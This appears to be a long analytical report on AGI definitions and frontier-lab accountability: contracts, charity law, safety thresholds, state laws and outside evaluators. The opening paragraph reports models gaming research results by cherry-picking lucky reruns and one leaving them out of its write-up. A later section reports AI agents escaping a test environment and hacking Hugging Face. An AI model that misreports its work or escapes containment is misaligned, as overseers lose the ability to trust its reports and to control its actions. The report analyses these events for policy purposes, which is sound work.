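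Both models also made their work look better than it was by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. If ten identical runs differ only by chance, the best will beat the average without any real improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such a system produced.

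Newer models had an advantage because they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without mentioning where the idea came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out.

This suggests that OpenAI had a long way to go to its 2028 goal, at least with the models it had released. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, reaches a similar view and warns that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Epoch's result does not refute OpenAI's claim about the intern, which nobody expected to invent techniques alone. Epoch tested only one technique and calls the results early, but it plans to repeat the test with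 other innovations. If OpenAI agreed in advance to a pass mark on a test of this kind, run by somebody else, its 2028 goal would have an end test and an outside judge.

### How far the public programs are a guide

All seven of the earlier programs depended on governments, while the frontier labs are mostly private companies competing with each other, so some of the lessons apply less well to them. A government program can continue for years without anybody wanting its results, as Japan's did. A company has to find customers or persuade investors to keep paying, so it has a reason to drop methods that don't work. Several labs can also try different methods at once, which Foray and colleagues recommend when nobody knows the best one. In practice, though, the leading labs all build on large language models.

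However, investors do not fully replace a review, because they may accept a vague goal as long as the company's value rises. A vague promise may even help raise the money, as Timothy O'Leary suspected it had for the Human Brain Project.

Competition also works differently when the goal has no agreed endpoint. Celera and the public genome project were racing to produce the same sequence, but AI labs can each define AGI to suit themselves. A lab that is behind its rivals in most respects can therefore announce that it has reached AGI, and one that is ahead can deny that anyone has.

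Drift is the hardest idea to apply to the labs. Congress was entitled to decide the goal of Strategic Computing, and DARPA should have asked Congress before changing it. A company's directors can usually change its products without asking the public, and nobody is entitled to decide what AGI means. According to Science News, the term first covered physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car, then only what a person can do at a computer, and more recently only most of the economically valuable part of that. A government agency that narrowed its goal this much without a vote would have had to justify the change.

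Stopping is harder for AI labs than it was for Apollo. The United States government could end Apollo by cutting its budget, and no American rival would have continued to the moon. If one AI lab stops, the others continue and may hire its staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. According to Kahn, Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs have shared safety standards. But Pachocki also argued that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses, and every competing lab can use that argument too.

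## AGI as a term in contract and charity law

A contract or a charity's legal purpose is harder to abandon than a voluntary slowdown, which a lab can reverse whenever it likes. OpenAI has written AGI into both. For years, its contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights that would end when AGI arrived. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, so its directors had a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

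### The clause in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that statement onward. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

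This fitted the nonprofit's purpose, since no investor would end up with a claim on AGI itself. It also meant that OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition of AGI and Microsoft from a strict one. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could take back its most valuable technology and perhaps sell it to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft would lose the technology just when its investment had paid off.

The clause determined who could sell the technology, but it didn't set a standard of care for handling it. Microsoft would have lost money if AGI were declared too early, and OpenAI if it were declared too late, so neither company's stake had much to do with safety.

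The charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too loose for a contract of this size. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

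This makes sense as a repayment term, though it is absurd as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft would keep the technology until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors in full. The word "able" still left room for argument, because somebody would have had to forecast whether the systems could earn the money before they had done so. OpenAI was also far from meeting the test. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of how the legal structures of AI companies affect their conduct, cites figures that put OpenAI's 2024 loss at $1.34 for every dollar of revenue.

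In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by declaring AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure service would remain the only cloud service through which software developers could connect to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

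The panel's role lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms based on dates. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

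Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. They are very likely right about the payments and the main license. The announcement did not mention the separate rights to research methods, so there is a little doubt about whether the clause still applies to those.

### A theorem prover and a dull product

Suppose OpenAI builds two systems. The first proves a famous conjecture but can do little else and earns almost nothing. The second only processes insurance claims and makes $100 billion in profit.

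| Standard | Theorem prover | Insurance product |
|---|---|---|
| Charter's wording | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Profit test | Not AGI | AGI |
| Expert panel | Probably not AGI, but depends on the definition used | Depends on the definition used |
| April 2026 terms | No effect on payments | No effect on payments |

Neither the theorem prover nor the insurance product is AGI under the charter's wording, because proving theorems and processing claims are both small parts of paid work. Under the profit test, the insurance product is AGI, however little it can do. The prover would also pass if it could be turned into a business worth $100 billion, but the proof alone would not qualify it.

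It is harder to say what the panel would have decided, because the companies referred to a contractual definition of AGI in February 2026 without stating it. If the experts had to apply the profit test, their work would have been mostly accounting, and they would have had to approve the insurance product. If they could use the charter's wording or their own judgment, they would probably have rejected both. They would have considered a system only after OpenAI declared it to be AGI, so they could not have acted if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

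A system could also meet the charter's definition of AGI but fail the profit test. If OpenAI built a system that does most jobs better than people, but several competitors sold equally good ones, competition might push prices so low that OpenAI never made $100 billion in profit. Microsoft would then keep its rights to the system.

The companies' terms thus depended first on an undefined word, then on a number, then on a panel's decision, and finally on fixed dates. OpenAI said that the new terms offered "greater predictability", which suggests that the uncertainty had been a burden. It had other reasons to renegotiate, including its wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change is only moderate evidence that the definition was unworkable. Under the new terms, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether Greg Brockman was right when he said in September 2026 that he thought AGI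 had arrived.

A fixed date works well for a debt, because the amount a company owes need not depend on what its AI systems can do. It works less well for a safety duty, because a precaution that starts in 2030 comes too late if a system becomes dangerous in 2028.

### A charity's purpose and who can enforce it

A nonprofit has no owners. Its founders state a purpose in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors have a legal duty to use its assets for that purpose. They have a lot of freedom in deciding how, but they may not keep the profits or move the assets to an unrelated purpose that pays better.

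The people a charity is supposed to help often cannot enforce this duty themselves, so the state does it for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated in 2015, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, even if the nonprofit incorporated elsewhere. Donors sometimes sue too, as Elon Musk did.

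Many charities have a purpose that nobody could ever complete, such as relieving poverty. This rarely causes much trouble, because a judge can tell spending on a soup kitchen from spending on a director's yacht. A court could stop an equally obvious diversion of OpenAI's assets without knowing what AGI is. But most important decisions at an AI lab are about whether to train or release a particular model, and people who sincerely want AGI to benefit humanity disagree about those.

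OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. In 2016 it told the tax authorities that its goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity". This phrase, quoted by Lévesque, does not mention AGI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI eventually dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, says the largest cut came in 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one.

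That cut attracted a lot of criticism, but its legal effect is doubtful. The certificate of incorporation sets the purpose that binds the directors, and Delaware's summary of the nonprofit's mission in October 2025 still included "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The shorter statement is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to present itself than of what its directors were allowed to do.

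### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The claims that went to trial were breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought $150 billion in damages, according to the headline of Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

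The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

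The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Even if Musk won the appeal, the ruling would most likely address only whether he had sued in time.

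So nobody in the case decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or what the mission meant. A longer trial might not have settled the meaning either. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jury would next have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misappropriated Musk's donations and broken promises to him. A court could answer both questions from letters and accounts, without deciding what would count as AGI or how OpenAI should make it benefit everyone. For example, it could find that the founders had promised to run a charity and had run a business instead.

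### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more leverage than Musk because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's Rob Bonta pressed it to.

Under a plan accepted in October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that states a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' profits.

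California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return. The main safety conditions were:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
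- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI therefore has to explain itself to an official who can question it and take it to court, so the arrangement has the main parts of accountability as Bovens defines it.

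The conditions avoid the problem in the Microsoft contract because none of them depends on OpenAI achieving AGI. The rule on directors covers all of OpenAI's technology, and a promise to reduce the risks to teenagers of "AI and of AGI" applies whether or not a system counts as AGI. The committee can stop a model without anyone first having to establish whether it is AGI.

The standard that the directors must apply depends on the same undefined goal. Because it excludes the stockholders' interests, a director cannot argue that a delay would cost too much, but can still argue that OpenAI should hurry because humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds AGI before a less careful rival does. That argument is about the mission, and OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar one when he defended fast training as a way to build defenses. A judge would find it hard to call such a director disloyal,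 since the mission does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to tell whether AGI has benefited everyone.

The annual report has the same weakness. A company trying to land on the moon can show progress by reporting which parts of the spacecraft work, but a company pursuing AGI that benefits humanity could choose to report its number of users, its grants to charity or its latest test scores, all of which would be relevant to some extent.

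### The first year of the conditions

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. A September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who had opposed the restructuring, reported the testimony. The campaign welcomed the testimony but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee had acted.

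The same review found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The remark fits poorly with an agreement that gives a committee of the nonprofit the final say on releases, though it may mean less than it seems to, because Taylor was answering a question about safety research.

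Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they supervise the company, they are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and it met that condition on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That still left nine of the foundation's eleven directors on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review.

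The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation weeks earlier and decided they did not need to stop it. The campaign therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the condition that directors consider only the mission. The word "potentially" is warranted, because the incident is good evidence of poor supervision but does not show that any director put profit first, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the committee had been told beforehand.

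In November 2026 Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with already public material. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices.

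OpenAI replied that the suit, which the court has not yet decided, singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesman, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta supervises charities and had negotiated the conditions himself, but he chose laws that let a judge decide whether OpenAI deceived people or endangered the public without deciding what its mission requires. Courts are familiar with the questions that consumer protection law raises, and that law applies equally to a lab that was never a charity and never mentioned AGI.

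Lévesque is more pessimistic about corporate structure in general. She compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a separate trust, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. Kolter's two delays are some evidence against such a sweeping conclusion, though they would be stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed how long they lasted and what they cost. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, even though the campaigners considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

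### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

According to the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case.

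This probability depends on what counts as success. Suppose forecasters give a rival a 60 percent chance of reaching Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" within two years, but only a 20 percent chance of building a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Only the first forecast would trigger the promise. The charter's definition points to the second, although forecasters could still disagree about what "most" means. OpenAI also did not say whose forecast would count, or who would decide whether a rival was careful enough.

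The condition that the rival must get close first creates another difficulty, because no lab ever has to stop if each believes it is slightly ahead. In a 2026 interview cited by Not For Private Gain, Altman predicted that OpenAI would have something in-house that deserved the name AGI by the end of the year. A company that expects to win within months can easily conclude that no rival is ahead of it. But Anthropic's best public model scored about as well as OpenAI's when Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, so anyone who shared Altman's optimism about OpenAI should probably have been optimistic about Anthropic too.

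It is uncertain whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work but omitted the promise. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a shared pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and in June OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guided its work.

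However, OpenAI did not withdraw the charter, which was still on its website in September 2026 with the promise intact. Altman wrote in April that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he did not announce a change to this one. If OpenAI has given up the promise, it has done so without saying so, which would be a fairly pure case of drift.

The restructuring may have given the promise some legal weight. Delaware's conditions require the company to use the charter's principles in carrying out its mission. California's are weaker because they require the company to publish the charter but only describe its principles as the ones it will use. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI may not quietly ignore a principle it told two states it would follow. But OpenAI would have a strong defense, because the charter gives only an example of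 what "might" trigger the promise and leaves the specifics to later agreements. To enforce the promise, a judge would have to find that a rival was close to building AGI, and no court has yet had to decide what that means.

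## Safety thresholds in place of a defined end

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival depends on somebody deciding how close that rival is to AGI. A lab can avoid that question with a safety framework. It names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and sets out the safeguards it will apply once a model reaches a given level of that ability, called a capability threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises filters against dangerous use, limits on who is exempt from those filters, and security against theft. Testers can find out how much a model helps with a weapon without deciding whether the model is AGI. The threshold also doesn't depend on revenue, so a narrow biology model that earned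 nothing might cross it, even though a system that made $100 billion processing insurance claims would not.

Naming the hazard also makes some failures easier to see than they would be under a promise to benefit humanity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its past estimate of the risk from these weapons.

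OpenAI and Google have frameworks of the same kind. In the version of its Preparedness Framework from April 2025, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". All three companies have one for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently:

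| Framework | Speed that crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the rate of progress | The fastest extended progress without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical level | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster progress, for example twice as fast | 2020 to 2024 |

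A lab improving its models two and a half times as fast as before would probably cross Anthropic's and Google's thresholds, but would be only halfway to OpenAI's Critical level.

### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has two parts:

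- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress in overall capabilities. The usual rate means both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress is likely to accelerate further.

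Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a lab would make two ninefold gains in one year, for a total gain of 81-fold.

An earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic ruled out in April 2026. The two readings differ greatly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity.

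Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model their work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster. If the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it much sooner.

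### METR's estimate

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR published its findings on November 5.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and may not carry over to open-ended work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR reached the estimate. The public part of the evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

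| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic may also have improved its models unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

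Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help competitors speed up their own research. This is a serious reason, but it also means that labs have the most reason to withhold the evidence most relevant to this threshold. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

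### What Anthropic had said in August

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

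METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was defensible as a central estimate, but no available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so it made the answer sound more certain than Anthropic believed it was.

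METR had criticized the previous report too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report's release.

The evidence is also getting harder to collect. By August, models scored so high on Anthropic's best research tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A lab without useful tests has to rely more on surveys, trends and forecasts, which leave more room for interpretation.

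### Who decided that the threshold had been met

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on November 6 that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both filings.

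Nearly every important word in the threshold had required someone's judgment:

| Wording | What someone had to decide | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | Whether a forecast was strong enough | Anthropic |
| "double the rate of progress" | Which models and which earlier period to compare | Anthropic for its own finding, METR for its estimate |
| "aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to combine, and how | Anthropic, adapting Epoch's index |
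| "substantially attributable" | How much of the acceleration came from AI | Anthropic, while METR gave its own estimate |

METR's estimate may have influenced Anthropic, since the company made its final decision five days later. But under the policy, Anthropic itself determines when the threshold is met. The chief executive and a designated employee called the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, then receive the decision. Their approval is required only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already pose.

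The word "expect" was useful because it allowed Anthropic to act before the evidence was complete. If the threshold had required an observed doubling, the company could have kept arguing about confidence intervals until the acceleration was obvious.

It also raised a question about when outside review is compulsory. On November 9 Anthropic reported that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. However, the policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Read literally, the policy means the company could cross the threshold without any of its models doing so, and it would then be unclear whether review was required.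 So far this has mattered little, because Anthropic had already asked METR to review its reports.

### What crossing it requires

At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also plans to publish risk reports and have outsiders review them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public and "not hard commitments".

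Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as a convincing argument that even a malicious employee with full access could do little to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet these standards alone.

Crossing the threshold also does not require Anthropic to stop. Until February 2026, the company had promised to pause training if a model reached a dangerous level and the company could not be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in a unilateral promise "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may be right, but a company can make the same argument at every level of danger, so it cannot tell from the argument alone when it should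 stop.

Anthropic still says it would strongly consider pausing in some circumstances. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The Chinese technology news site 机器之心 reported the delay in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The delay suggests that the company takes the danger seriously, but Amodei chose when it would begin and how long it would last.

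Anthropic can also change the thresholds. It has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose each change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes what changed. These changes are not drift as defined here, because the people entitled to make them do so openly.

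Changing a safety policy can still disappoint people who relied on the old version. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that dropping the pause broke promises on which people had based important decisions. He also expects labs to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that a lab would probably treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically was not. If he is right, the thresholds reflect a company's judgment more than they constrain it.

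A change can also make a policy stricter. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the design of future models. Anthropic argues for flexibility on the grounds that nobody can yet specify which tests will detect a danger or which safeguards will be enough. That is a good reason to revise a threshold, but it does not explain why the company that wants to proceed should make the final decision on the revision.

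### California's and New York's laws

Two states have passed laws requiring some of these practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

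New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and uses the same computing threshold, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to a lab's promises, but the lab writes most of them. A large developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and covers SB 53 in separate documents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons, serious crimes committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control, but not faster AI research. California probably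 could not penalize Anthropic simply for mishandling its AI research threshold, although the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Counting to 10^26

Lawmakers chose a computing threshold because developers can estimate the number of operations before they train a model, and can count them without defining intelligence. But the count is a proxy for danger, and it has become less reliable.

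In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Many had used far fewer, and some had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to better algorithms. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, though it would still need a lot of computing power for experiments. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about limits based on pretraining loss.

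The law may still cover these models, because the training total under SB 53 includes the original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a lab used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, each stage would fall below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed it. New York's amended law probably has the same rule, since it borrows so much from California's.

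backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning. If that is correct, Anthropic's count is close to California's, and many of its 2026 models probably were not frontier models in the legal sense. There is still some doubt about any model built on an earlier one, because the earlier model's operations would count too.

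Anthropic is very likely still covered, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded it. But SB 53 requires a report on a new release only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a very capable smaller model without being legally required to publish a report on it.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. That would cover more models, though perhaps not for long. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in about two years a lab could do with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^26. If they became nine times as efficient each year, that would happen in about one year. A threshold based on tested abilities would not become outdated as algorithms improved, but someone would have to choose the tests.

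### Outsiders inside the labs

In the fall of 2026, two labs let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station at large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

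These assessors can learn about models before the public does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and track the share of the company's research that AI performs. METR needed this kind of access to identify the gap between the public and private August reports.

These arrangements supply the three parts of accountability in Bovens's definition unevenly:

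| Arrangement | What the lab must explain | Who can question and judge it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Its risks, every three to six months | Its executives, board and trust, with some outside review | Internal action or loss of reputation |
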